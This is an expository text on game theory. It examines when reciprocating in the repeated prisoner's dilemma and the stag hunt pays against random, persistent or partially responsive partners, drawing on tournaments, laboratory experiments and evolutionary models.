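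The single-round argument for defecting applies here just as it does against a partner who flips a coin. Knowing all of the partner's future moves would not change a player's best choice, which is to defect in every round.

From round 2 of the table onward, the alternating partner cooperates after each of the tit-for-tat player's cooperative moves and defects after each defection, exactly as another tit-for-tat player would in a cycle of retaliation. A player who looked only at this record would conclude that the partner's responsiveness is 1, when it is 0. To distinguish the two, the player has to break the pattern, for example by cooperating twice in a row. A tit-for-tat partner would then also cooperate twice, while the alternating partner would keep alternating.

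### Partners who tend to repeat themselves

Many things that don't respond to anybody still tend to keep doing what they just did. A machine that was working or broken a minute ago, for example, is probably still that way. Lesigang and colleagues call a strategy self-reactive if it depends only on the player's own past move. The most persistent such strategy is what Akin calls Repeat, which makes the same move again regardless of what the opponent did.

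Suppose a partner is equally likely to start with either move, then repeats its last move with probability *s* and switches otherwise. On average, it cooperates half the time. When *s* is 0.5 it is a coin-tosser, when *s* is 0 it alternates, and when *s* is 1 it follows Repeat and never changes its move. By copying the partner's last move, tit-for-tat in effect predicts that the partner will repeat it, and this prediction is right with probability *s*.

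When the forecast is right, the tit-for-tat player and the partner make the same move, and the player earns R or P equally often, for an average of 2. When it is wrong, the player earns T or S equally often, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is therefore 2.5 − 0.5*s*, which is 2.25 against the coin-tosser and 2.05 against a partner who repeats nine moves in ten. The player earns less as the forecasts improve, while always defecting earns 3 at every value of *s*.

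The size of this effect depends on the payoffs, and in some versions of the dilemma there is no effect. In what Lesigang and colleagues call additive games, each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, so long-run earnings depend on how often each player makes each move and not on which moves coincide. One example is the game in which a cooperator loses *c* and the partner gains *b*. A tit-for-tat player there earns half of *b* − *c* a round at any value of *s*, however well or badly the partner's last move predicts the next. Axelrod's payoffs are not additive, because T + S is 5 and R + P is 4. But in any prisoner's dilemma, copying a persistent partner earns no more than defecting.

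Persistence also produces a milder version of the alternating partner's trap. Suppose *s* is 0.9. The tit-for-tat player copies the partner's previous move, and the partner's next move matches that copied move 82% of the time, because the partner has either repeated twice or switched twice. So the partner cooperates 82% of the time after the player cooperates and 18% of the time after the player defects. The apparent responsiveness is 0.64, about the same as the 0.644 that Backhaus and Breitmoser found in people who had just cooperated, even though this partner ignores the player's moves. A player who mistakes this for responsiveness is seeing only the partner's tendency to repeat itself. Someone who wants to measure responsiveness should choose some moves independently of what the partner has done, most simply by tossing a coin.

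### When copying pays

Forecasting a partner's next move helps when the best move depends on it. A standard example is the stag hunt, which Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms gives each hunter a payoff of 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting stag alone.

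| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here stag is the better choice if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 3/4, and hare is better below that. Someone who thinks the other hunter is equally likely to do either will hunt hare, as Skyrms notes, since stag would be worth only 2 on average.

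If hunting stag counts as cooperating, a tit-for-tat player starts with stag and then copies the partner's last move. Copying is still a mistake against a coin-tosser, because it earns 2.5 a round while always hunting hare earns 3. It is a mistake against random partners in general, because their last move carries no information about their next. The best choice is always to hunt stag if the partner does so more than three quarters of the time, and always to hunt hare if the partner hunts stag less often than that.

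Now let the partner repeat its last move with probability *s*. After the partner has hunted stag, it will do so again with probability *s*, and hunting stag is worth 4*s* to the player. That is more than 3 when *s* is above 3/4. After the partner has hunted hare, it will switch to stag with probability 1 − *s*, and hunting hare is better as long as *s* is above 1/4. When *s* is above 3/4, both conditions hold, and the player should do whatever the partner did last. Copying is then the best reply among all possible strategies, because the player can't affect the partner's future moves and need only make the best choice for each round. (The exception is the first round, when there is nothing to copy and hare is the better choice.)

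These are the average earnings per round against the persistent partner in both games:

| Chance that the partner repeats its move | Dilemma: tit-for-tat | Dilemma: always defect | Stag hunt: tit-for-tat | Stag hunt: always hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (alternates) | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 (coin toss) | 2.25 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.125 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 3 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 1 (never changes) | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

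The partner in the last two columns could be a machine instead of a hunter. Skyrms borrows another example from Hume, in which two men must both pull their oars for a boat to move. One of them could be replaced by a motor-driven oar with a loose connection, which tends to run for a while and then stop for a while. If the motor is steady enough, the remaining rower should row when it was running a moment ago and rest when it wasn't. The rower is predicting what the motor will do next from what it just did, although his moves look like reciprocity to an observer. He doesn't have to believe that the motor intends anything or will notice who is rowing.

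For copying to work, the partner must also be likely to repeat its last move. Against the alternating partner, the tit-for-tat player hunts stag alone every other round and averages 1.5, the worst result in the table. Doing the opposite of the partner's last move works better, earning 4 and 3 in alternate rounds.

Skyrms also uses the stag hunt to describe the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a continuation probability of 0.6, each player chooses either grim trigger or always defect for the whole game. Two grim-trigger players expect 7.5 points each, and two defectors expect 5. If one player picks each strategy, the grim-trigger player expects 4 and the defector 7. Each player therefore does best by matching the other's strategy, which makes the game a stag hunt. But grim trigger is worth matching only because it responds to the other player's moves.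 Against a computer that tosses a coin for each move, always defecting earns an expected 7.5 points and grim trigger about 6.1.

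## How responsive must a partner be before cooperation pays?

A random partner has a responsiveness of 0, and a tit-for-tat partner has a responsiveness of 1. Many partners fall between the two, such as a person who returns most favours or a program that copies moves with some errors. Cooperating with them brings only part of the benefit that full reciprocity would. Whether that is enough can be calculated from the payoffs, the chance of another round and the partner's responsiveness.

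### The threshold

Take the version of the dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses *c* and the partner gains *b*. Suppose that the partner's chance of cooperating depends only on the player's last move. A player who cooperates in this round instead of defecting loses *c* immediately. The partner's chance of cooperating in the next round then goes up by *r*, which is worth *rb* to the player on average. The next round takes place with probability δ. After that the partner is responding to a newer move, so the original choice has no further effect. Cooperation therefore pays when

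δ*rb* > *c*.

If cooperating takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 3, and δ is 0.9, cooperation is worthwhile only when *r* is above 0.37. With a partner whose *r* is 0.5, the player gives up 1 point and gets back 1.35 on average. With a partner whose *r* is 0.25, the player gets back less than 0.7. The comparison is the same in every round, so the player should either always cooperate or always defect. If *r* is 0, as with a random partner, cooperation is never worthwhile.

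The partner's overall generosity does not affect the choice. Suppose a generous partner cooperates 90% of the time after the player cooperates and 70% of the time after the player defects, while a stingy partner cooperates 40% of the time after the player cooperates and never after the player defects. With the numbers above, the player should defect against the generous partner, whose *r* is 0.2, and cooperate with the stingy one, whose *r* is 0.4. The player still earns more from the generous partner, about 2.1 points a round compared with 0.2.

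The inequality also has no term for the partner's intentions. Hamilton's rule in biology has a similar form and doesn't depend on intentions either. It predicts that an animal will help a relative when their relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost.

### Partial tit-for-tat

A partial tit-for-tat partner copies the player's last move with a fixed probability *k* and does the opposite otherwise. It cooperates with probability *k* after cooperation and 1 − *k* after defection, so its responsiveness is 2*k* − 1. A partner that copies three quarters of moves, for example, has a responsiveness of one half.

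Pool and Grofman use a threshold for *k* that they had derived in earlier work. It applies to games in which R + P equals T + S, when another round is certain to follow. Always cooperating is then the best reply if

*k* > (T − S) / 2(R − S),

and always defecting is the best reply if *k* is lower. This is the same condition as before. In such a game, *c* is T − R and *b* is R − S, so T − S is *b* + *c*. The threshold becomes (*b* + *c*)/2*b*, and *k* is above it exactly when 2*k* − 1 is above *c*/*b*. Since 2*k* − 1 is the partner's responsiveness, the condition is *rb* > *c*, with δ equal to 1.

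Pool and Grofman's own game had payoffs of 8 for defecting alone, 5 for joint cooperation, 0 for joint defection and −3 for cooperating alone. Cooperating therefore costs 3 and gives the partner 8, so *r* must be above 3/8 and *k* above 11/16. These are the average earnings per round:

| Copying probability | Responsiveness | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
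| 5/8 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 |
| 11/16 | 3/8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7/8 | 3/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

A small change in the partner can therefore reverse the best reply. The best reply is constant defection against a partner who copies 68% of moves and constant cooperation against one who copies 70%, although the two replies earn nearly the same payoff that close to the threshold.

### Why alternating can be best with Axelrod's payoffs

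With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating earns 2 points less than defecting if the partner cooperates, but only 1 point less if the partner defects. The partner's cooperation also adds more to a defector's payoff, which rises from 1 to 5, than to a cooperator's, which rises from 0 to 3. Ideally, then, a player would cooperate when the partner is likely to defect and defect when the partner is likely to cooperate. Alternating between cooperation and defection does this against a partial tit-for-tat partner who copies the player's last move more often than not.

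Suppose the game goes on for a long time and future points count as much as present ones. A player who always cooperates averages 3*k* a round, and one who always defects averages 5 − 4*k*. An alternating player earns 3(1 − *k*) when cooperating, because the partner is then responding to a defection, and 1 + 4*k* when defecting, for an average of 2 + *k*/2. Here are some examples:

| Copying probability | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
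|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 | **3.00** |
| 0.6 | 1.80 | 2.30 | **2.60** |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | **2.38** | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | **2.70** | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| 1 | **3.00** | 2.50 | 1.00 |

Always defecting is best when *k* is below 2/3, alternating is best between 2/3 and 4/5, and always cooperating is best above 4/5. No more complicated plan does better, because the partner's next move depends only on the player's last one. The player therefore needs to remember only that move, and a rule based on it alone must settle into one of these three patterns.

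In terms of responsiveness, the two boundaries are 1/3 and 3/5. Both rise when the game might end soon:

| Continuation probability | Always defect if *r* is below | Always cooperate if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | never |

At 0.6, constant cooperation is not the best reply even to a perfect tit-for-tat partner, as Axelrod and Hamilton's alternating newcomer showed.

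With these payoffs, generosity raises the responsiveness a partner needs. A partner who always returns cooperation but forgives some defections needs a responsiveness of at least 2/3 to make constant cooperation the best reply, even if the game never ends. A partial tit-for-tat partner needs only 3/5, because it sometimes defects on a player who cooperates, which makes exploiting it less profitable.

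### Do people respond to the threshold?

Pool and Grofman tested this on 41 people aged 15 to 21 from around Mannheim and Heidelberg in West Germany, most of them at secondary school. Each played three games of 100 rounds at a typewriter terminal and collected their winnings in pfennigs after each game. They knew they were playing against a computer. In each game the computer copied their last move with probability 5/8 or 7/8, so defection was the best reply in some games and cooperation in others.

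Knowing the game's length discourages cooperation less here than it would between two people who reason about each other. A program that mechanically copies the player's previous move will still do so in round 100, so cooperating in round 99 can be worthwhile. Only in the last round is there no later move to influence, and cooperation fell to 14% in that round.

In some games, participants also read a hint that supposedly came from a spy in the computer room. It told them that the computer kept to one strategy for the whole game, and that this strategy might depend on their own previous moves. These are the cooperation rates, leaving out the first and last rounds:

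| | Computer copies 5/8 of moves | Computer copies 7/8 of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Always defect | Always cooperate |
| Cooperation without the hint | 25.2% | 42.8% |
| Cooperation with the hint | 36.5% | 55.3% |
| Cooperation overall | 30.3% | 48.5% |

All but six of the participants cooperated more with the program that copied more. From the first game to the second, 16 of the 21 people whose partner became more responsive cooperated more, and 17 of the 20 whose partner became less responsive cooperated less.

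People cooperated more with the more responsive program, but the difference was much smaller than the theory predicts. The shortfall was largest against that program, where it also lost them the most money. Cooperating in 48.5% of rounds against it earns about 2.5 pfennigs a round out of a possible 4, while cooperating in 30.3% of rounds against the less responsive program earns about 2.7 out of a possible 3.

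Chance explains only part of this. Over 20 moves, a program that copies with probability 5/8 has about a one-in-three chance of copying more than 11/16 of them, so a player could easily take it for a partner worth cooperating with. Even over 99 moves, the chance is about 8%. But a program that copies with probability 7/8 has less than a 1% chance of copying less than 11/16 of them over 20 moves. A player who knew what to look for would have recognised this program early and cooperated for the rest of the game. Most participants presumably did not know, and the hint was supposed to help them.

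In the first game, the hint worked as intended. People who had read it cooperated with the more responsive program 55% of the time, compared with 37% for those who had not, while cooperation with the less responsive program was about the same in both groups. When the copying probability then dropped from 7/8 to 5/8, people without the hint cut their cooperation from 37% to 17%, but people with the hint unexpectedly cut theirs only from 55% to 47%. That second group had just six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

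The hint was true of both programs, since even the less responsive one reacted to the player's moves, but it left out how strongly they reacted. Some participants may have concluded that a partner who responds at all is worth cooperating with, which is wrong when *r* is 1/4 and the threshold is 3/8. Pool and Grofman suspect that the hint misled some people into cooperating while helping others see that cooperating wasn't worthwhile. As evidence, they note that cooperation with the less responsive program varied much more from person to person among those who had read the hint.

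In 2001, the psychologists Baker and Rachlin also found that people cooperated more when their partner was more likely to reciprocate. In a follow-up experiment, students played 100 rounds against a computer that ran a loose version of either tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. Students who saw a spinner and knew that it decided the computer's moves cooperated more with tit-for-tat, while those who believed they were playing against a person cooperated more with win-stay, lose-shift.

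Rachlin's explanation is that people have learned from experience that other people react to reward and punishment and machines usually don't. A win-stay, lose-shift partner does react to them, since it repeats a move that scored well. The explanation is speculative, but the experiment suggests that people's play depends on both what they think their partner is and how it responds.

### Playing against a known rule

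People who don't know how their partner plays may understandably miss the best reply. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed this difficulty by telling participants they were playing a computer that used grim trigger. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rule before starting, and in every round the screen showed the computer's move before they chose their own.

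In an earlier study by Murnighan and Roth (1983), participants believed that they were playing against a different person in each session, but they were all playing against the experimenter, who used either tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Cooperation depended on both the payoffs and the continuation probability, as the theory predicts. But because participants had to guess their opponent's strategy, it was impossible to tell whether a poor choice came from a wrong guess or a miscalculation.

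In Duffy and colleagues' game, the payoffs were 120 for defecting alone, 75 for joint cooperation, 30 for joint defection and 15 for cooperating alone. As with Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner earns more than defecting when the continuation probability is above one half. Everyone played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities: 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7. The best plan was to cooperate throughout the eight games at 0.67 and 0.7 and defect throughout the other 16.

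Mistakes would have been harder to identify if the computer had played tit-for-tat. In an earlier version of the paper, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024) explain that constant cooperation would then be best only at continuation probabilities above 0.75, and that cooperating after a defection would not necessarily be an error. With their payoffs, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to alternate defection and cooperation whenever the continuation probability is between 1/6 and 3/4, a range that includes five of the six values they used. There is never a reason to alternate against grim trigger, because after one defection the computer's responsiveness is 0 for the rest of the game.

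The design removes several common explanations for how people play. Players don't have to guess what the partner will do or worry that it might not trust them. They have little reason to be kind to it, and their answers to questions about altruism and reciprocity did not predict how much they cooperated. The remaining explanation is that they calculate whether to take a gain now or protect a larger one later.

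Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers made the theoretically best choice in all 48 rounds. In later laboratory sessions with longer games, 3 of 101 students did so over 99 rounds. This is a harsh standard, since someone with a 95% chance of choosing correctly in each round would have only about a 9% chance of getting all 48 right. But average performance was also low. Students made the best choice in about 65% of rounds and online workers in about 60%, while cooperating every time would have matched the best choice in 54% of rounds.

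The students did respond to the continuation probability, cooperating in the first round of 10% of games at 0.1 and 76% at 0.7. Duffy and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments between people that this rate would rise only from about 46% to 56% among inexperienced players who faced each other. Knowing the partner's rule therefore seems to help a good deal.

The worst results came just below the threshold, at a continuation probability of 0.4. More than half of the students began by cooperating, although always defecting earns 140 points on average and always cooperating earns 125. One would expect the most mistakes here, because such a small difference is easy to miss. But the size of the difference can't be the whole explanation. Choosing the wrong plan loses 40 points at 0.1 and 60 points at 0.7, yet students made fewer first-round mistakes at 0.1. Caution about risk can't explain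 the extra cooperation either, because it should make people defect more.

Most participants also cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game. This can never raise a player's payoff against grim trigger, and the screen showed that the computer would defect. About a quarter of the students and 30% of the online workers did it in three or more games. Some may have been checking that the computer followed its rule, but that would hardly take three games. The mistake became less common with practice but did not disappear.

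Many participants also cooperated for several rounds and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the game was about to end. This became more common with practice. In the laboratory sessions, one student defected for the first time in round 6 of a game that happened to end there, and gained 45 points by it. Two games later the student tried this again, but the game went on to round 15, and the computer's punishment left the student 360 points worse off than constant cooperation would have. In both games, the chance of another round was 0.85 after every round.

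Duffy and colleagues think inattention explains much of this. In their model, a player forms a rough estimate of what cooperation is worth in the current game and combines it with a default belief from life outside the laboratory. The rougher the estimate, the more the player relies on the default. To test the model, they gave participants seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. High scorers earned more and were less likely to cooperate after defecting. Among low scorers, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more, although patience should make no difference in a game that lasts a few minutes. This fits the model, but patience was one of seven traits they measured, and the link was only marginal among the online workers.

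These mistakes make experiments between people harder to interpret. When someone defects right after a round of joint cooperation, other researchers have counted it as a slip, but the player may be betting that the game is about to end. Some cooperation that looks like kindness or trust may also be a miscalculation. Duffy and colleagues find it hard to imagine that people would make fewer mistakes against a human partner, whose strategy they would also have to guess. That is plausible but not certain, because people have had far more practice with partners who can forgive them than with a program that never cooperates again after a defection.

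## Why keep reciprocating when the partner might be random?

Duffy and colleagues told their participants exactly how the partner would play. Usually a player starts without knowing whether the partner will respond to their moves at all. With Axelrod's payoffs, reciprocating with a partner who tosses a coin earns 0.75 points a round less than always defecting, while always defecting against a reciprocator gives up about 2 points a round. Because wrongly defecting loses so many more points, reciprocating can be the better choice even when the partner is probably random.

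### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the partner is either a tit-for-tat player or a coin-tosser, and the game lasts 200 rounds. These are the expected totals for three strategies:

| Player's strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against a coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 600 | 449 |
| Always defect | 204 | 600 |
| Cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect | 600 | 597 |

Take the first two rows, and let *m* be the chance that the partner reciprocates. In a long game, tit-for-tat earns 3 − 1 = 2 points a round more than constant defection against a reciprocator, and 3 − 2.25 = 0.75 less against a coin-tosser. It is the better choice when

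2*m* > 0.75(1 − *m*),

which means that *m* must be above 0.75/2.75, or about 27%. A player who thinks the partner is twice as likely to be tossing a coin as to be reciprocating should still play tit-for-tat.

The threshold is higher in short games, at 34% for ten rounds and 43% for five, because the 5 points that a defector takes from a reciprocator in the first round matter more. It also depends on how often the random partner would cooperate. If the random partner would cooperate only 10% of the time, tit-for-tat loses very little against it, so a 5% chance of reciprocity is enough. If it would cooperate 90% of the time, the chance of reciprocity has to be above 46%.

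### What a few rounds reveal

A player can do much better by using what they learn about the partner's type, which neither tit-for-tat nor constant defection does.

If the player cooperates in every round, a tit-for-tat partner will too. A coin-tosser has only a 1 in 32 chance of cooperating five times in a row, so five straight cooperations are 32 times as likely from a reciprocator. After seeing them, a player who began at the 27% threshold would put the chance of a reciprocator at 92%, and one who began at 10% would put it at 78%. A single defection would show that the partner is the coin-tosser, because a tit-for-tat partner who never makes mistakes would not defect against someone who has only cooperated.

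The last row of the table shows grim trigger, which acts on this evidence and is used here as a test. Over a 200-round game, it scores only about 3 points less than constant defection against a random partner and 396 points more against a reciprocator. It therefore beats constant defection on average if the chance that the partner is a reciprocator is above 0.75%.

Uncertainty about the partner gives a player a very strong reason to start by cooperating, but a much weaker one to keep playing tit-for-tat. By round 200, there is no real doubt that a random partner is random, yet a tit-for-tat player still copies that partner's previous move.

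Giving up after any single defection, as grim trigger does, is too hasty if partners make mistakes. Suppose a reciprocator makes the wrong move 1% of the time. If the partner cooperates once and then defects, a coin-tosser is about 25 times as likely as a reciprocator to produce this record. But if the partner cooperates 20 times before first defecting, a reciprocator is about 17,000 times as likely as a coin-tosser to produce the record, so the player should overlook the defection.

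No matter how long both players cooperate, a player can't tell from that alone whether the partner is a reciprocator or an unconditional cooperator. The difference matters because the player could earn 5 points a round by defecting against an unconditional cooperator, instead of 3 by cooperating. To find out, the player has to defect at least once and see how the partner responds.

Against a tit-for-tat partner, a single test defection loses only one point if the player then cooperates through the retaliation. The player earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, and cooperation resumes. But if the player goes straight back to copying the partner's last move, the two alternate retaliations, and the player loses an average of half a point per round for as long as the cycle lasts. Against a grim-trigger partner, the test ends cooperation for good and loses about 2 points in every remaining round.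 Discovering an unconditional cooperator gains the player roughly the same amount per round. In a long game, then, the test is worthwhile only if unconditional cooperators are more common than partners who never forgive.

In Axelrod's second tournament, David Gladstein's program Tester defected on the first move to test whether its partner would retaliate. If the partner ever did, Tester cooperated as an apology and switched to tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it went on to defect every other move. Tester exploited a few programs but finished 46th of 63, and it placed 36th in reruns by Knight and colleagues.

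### How tournament programs looked for RANDOM

Axelrod told the entrants to his first tournament that RANDOM would be competing. Several prepared for it with tests that measured different things.

Tideman and Chieruzzi's program punished each new run of defections for one move longer than the last, so against a partner who kept defecting it would end up defecting nearly all the time. Under certain conditions it offered a fresh start by cooperating twice. One condition was that the partner's number of defections differed from a coin-tosser's expected number by at least three standard deviations. After 100 moves, that means 35 defections or fewer, or 65 or more. A coin-tosser almost never gets that far from 50, so RANDOM hardly ever got a fresh start, and the program scored 573 against it out of a possible 600 or so.

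This test counts defections but ignores their timing. Two tit-for-tat players caught in a cycle of retaliation each defect half the time, as a coin-tosser does on average, even though each player's every move is a response to the other's. Such a partner would benefit most from a fresh start.

Graaskamp's program was more careful about this. It played tit-for-tat for 50 moves, defected on move 51, played tit-for-tat for five more and then assessed its partner's type. If the partner seemed random, it defected for the rest of the game. The defection on move 51 showed how the partner responded to something other than cooperation. But waiting until after move 56 lost the program about 42 points against RANDOM, when a few rounds would usually have been enough to tell a random player from a reciprocator. The test defection also lowered some partners' scores. Grim trigger earned 150 points from the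 first 50 moves but only 157 from the remaining 150.

Downing's program had the most thorough method, because it estimated the two numbers that define responsiveness, the partner's chance of cooperating after the program cooperated (*c*) and after it defected (*d*). With Axelrod's payoffs, constant cooperation is worth 3*c* points a round and constant defection 1 + 4*d*. Downing set both estimates to one half at the start, as if the partner were tossing a coin. Cooperation therefore looked worth 1.5 points a round and defection 3, so the program defected on its first two moves.

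When Downing's program defected on the assumption that its partner was unresponsive, tit-for-tat retaliated. This lowered the program's estimate of *d* until cooperation looked worth trying, and the program then learned that tit-for-tat would return it. Grim trigger also retaliated, but it never cooperated again. The defection had made it unresponsive, as the program had assumed, so the program could learn only that this partner always defected.

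DOWNING, which began by assuming that its partners were unresponsive, finished tenth in Axelrod's first tournament. Axelrod calculated that it would have won if it had begun by assuming they were responsive, with an average of 542 points compared with tit-for-tat's 504. Only the starting guess differed between the two versions. This is probably the best evidence from the tournaments for initially treating an unknown partner as responsive, although the revision was made after the results were in and the opponents could not adapt to it.

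The optimistic guess, that a partner would respond to what a program did, was also accurate. Only one of the 15 programs was RANDOM. When a program cooperated on its first move, 83% of partners cooperated on their next move, compared with 29% when it defected.

Axelrod concluded from this that to do well against RANDOM, a program had to give up early on a partner that seemed unresponsive. Programs that did so also misjudged partners that would have responded. Grim trigger, for example, scored 157 points more than tit-for-tat did against RANDOM, but fell behind it by far more against Downing's and Graaskamp's programs.

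The balance would be different in a field with more random players, and a program can check for randomness without losing so many points. Borufsen's program checked every 25 moves whether its partner looked random. It could also break out of alternating retaliation, which made it less likely to mistake a responsive partner for a random one. Knight and colleagues suggest that these precautions brought little benefit in 1980, when the program came third in a very cooperative field. The precautions were more useful when Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a later tournament by Stewart and Plotkin. Borufsen's program then came second and tit-for-tat fourth.

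### When a small doubt is enough

So far the player has been uncertain about a partner who follows a fixed rule. A partner who reasons may benefit from keeping the player uncertain. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) used this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* to explain why people cooperate when they know in advance which round is last, even though, by the usual argument, rational players should defect throughout.

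In the model, a player called Column believes there is a small chance, *q*, that the other player, Row, can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row is a rational player who wants points, as Column is. If Row ever defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, Column learns that Row is the rational type, and both defect for the rest of the game.

A rational Row therefore has a reason to behave like a tit-for-tat player, at least until near the end of the game. By defecting, Row would gain a little now but lose whatever cooperation Column's doubt would have made possible. Column, in turn, risks little by cooperating while the doubt lasts. If Column cooperates until Row defects and then always defects, Column suffers at most one bad round and could get cooperation for the rest of the game.

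Kreps and colleagues derive a bound from this. With Axelrod's payoffs, a rational Row will copy Column's moves with certainty as long as more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds remain. If *q* is 10%, that is 62 rounds, so in a 200-round game Row plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 138. If *q* is 1%, it is 602 rounds, so the bound doesn't apply to a 200-round game.

The true numbers are probably better than this. In an example where Row is certain to play tit-for-tat, a related bound allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although Column should defect only in the last one. Kreps and colleagues also prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length, so a long enough game is mostly cooperative.

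Imitating tit-for-tat can work even if Column isn't deceived. Suppose Column knows that Row is rational, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row will still imitate tit-for-tat to try to fool Column, and Column will pretend to be fooled because both earn more that way. The same happens with further layers of doubt, as long as Row's rationality is not common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

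Kreps and colleagues say cooperation needs a small amount of the "right kind" of uncertainty, and doubt about whether Row is random would be the wrong kind. Suppose Column thinks Row is either rational or a coin-tosser. Rational players defect in the last round whatever they believe. A move in the round before cannot change what Row does in the last round, because a coin-tosser ignores it and a rational player will defect anyway. Rational players therefore defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Row also gains nothing by pretending to be a coin-tosser, because Column's best reply to a coin-tosser is to defect.

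Doubts about the partner's tastes are an intermediate case. Kreps and colleagues consider players who each suspect that the other might prefer joint cooperation to defecting while the other cooperates. Cooperation until near the end is then possible, but only if both players have this doubt. Even then they may defect throughout, because each has to expect the other to cooperate. Tit-for-tat avoids this problem because a tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating, whatever they expect the partner to do.

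In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model in an experiment and concluded that it predicted people's behaviour well. That supports the idea that people cooperate partly so that their partners will think they are reciprocators, a motive that makes sense only if the partner is paying attention.

### Could natural selection have made the same bet?

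People often cooperate in laboratory games that they play once, anonymously, with someone they will never meet again. Such a partner can't reciprocate, so cooperating is as unprofitable as it would be with a coin-tosser. In the inequality from the previous section, δ*rb* > *c*, *r* is zero with a coin-tosser and δ is zero in a one-shot game, so cooperation brings no return in either case.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, argue that such generosity is a by-product of reciprocity. Nobody can be sure that they will never meet a particular stranger again. Mistaking a repeated relationship for a single meeting loses all the later benefits, while the opposite mistake wastes one act of kindness.

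They tested the argument with simulated populations of 500 players who evolved over 10,000 generations. Each player met one partner, either for a single round or for a repeated game. Players used an imperfect cue to judge which kind of game was more likely, then played either tit-for-tat or constant defection. In the first generation, players who believed the game was one-shot almost always defected, but their chance of cooperating in that situation could evolve.

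In a typical run, half of the games were one-shot, and cooperating gave the partner three times what it took from the player. Players who concluded that a game was one-shot were wrong 16% of the time. They still evolved to cooperate in 87% of the games they judged to be one-shot when repeated games averaged 5 rounds, and in 96% when the average was 10.

The arithmetic behind this is similar to the 27% calculation. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 3. In a five-round game with a tit-for-tat partner, a cooperator earns 10 points and a defector earns 3, so cooperating gains 7. In a one-shot game, cooperating loses 1. If the chance of a repeated game is 16%, the expected gain is 0.16 × 7 = 1.12, which exceeds the expected loss of 0.84. This assumes that the partner also cooperates. If fewer than about 78% of partners in repeated games do, cooperating loses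 points on average.

Better information reduced this generosity but did not eliminate it. With a clearer cue, players who believed that a game was one-shot were wrong only 7% of the time, and in ten-round games they still evolved to cooperate in 47% of those cases. In other runs, Delton and colleagues fixed the link between belief and action and instead let players evolve how much evidence they needed to conclude that a game was one-shot. Players became so reluctant to reach that conclusion that they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

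### Objections to the evolutionary argument

In the simulations, defecting early greatly reduces what a player can gain, because the player keeps defecting even if the game turns out to be long, and tit-for-tat partners stop cooperating in response. McNally and Tanner objected that real people are more flexible. They may defect at first and cooperate once they see that the relationship will continue, and their partners may forgive them.

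With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who defects once against a tit-for-tat partner and then always cooperates loses only 1 point compared with cooperating from the start. Against a coin-tosser, the opening defection gains 1.5 points on average. It is disastrous only against partners who do not forgive, so how cautious the first move should be depends on how many such partners there are.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, accepted that flexible strategies would weaken the effect but maintained that selection would still favour generosity. Matthew Zefferman then ran simulations that included such strategies. Raihani and Bshary (2015) report in *Why humans might help strangers* that the advantage of cooperating in apparently one-shot games shrank greatly in these simulations, and that selection sometimes acted against cooperation.

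Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains*, answered that their model predicted these results. In the cases where generosity failed to evolve, defecting first was the best opening even for a player certain the game would be long, so mistaking a long game for a short one did no harm. This answer is correct for the model, but accepting it means giving up the claim in the earlier reply that flexibility would never change the direction of selection. As Raihani and Bshary point out, experiments are still needed to settle whether people forgive a partner who defects first and then cooperates.

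Raihani and Bshary add another reason to open with cooperation, which is that people outside the laboratory can usually leave a partner. A small favour to a stranger, such as helping with a heavy bag, is a way to find out whether the stranger is worth knowing, and the helper can walk away if nothing comes back. A random partner can therefore take advantage of the helper only briefly, while someone who doesn't offer help risks missing a good relationship.

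*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) challenges Delton and Krasnow's explicit assumption that repeated meetings had already produced reciprocity. In its models, two players take turns transferring any part of an endowment, and each transfer doubles in value. A strategy specifies how much to give first and how much to give in response to each possible transfer. Cooperation evolved readily when players could only match, raise or lower what they had received. It collapsed when the models also allowed "ambiguous" reciprocity, giving back more than a stingy partner gave and less than a generous one did.

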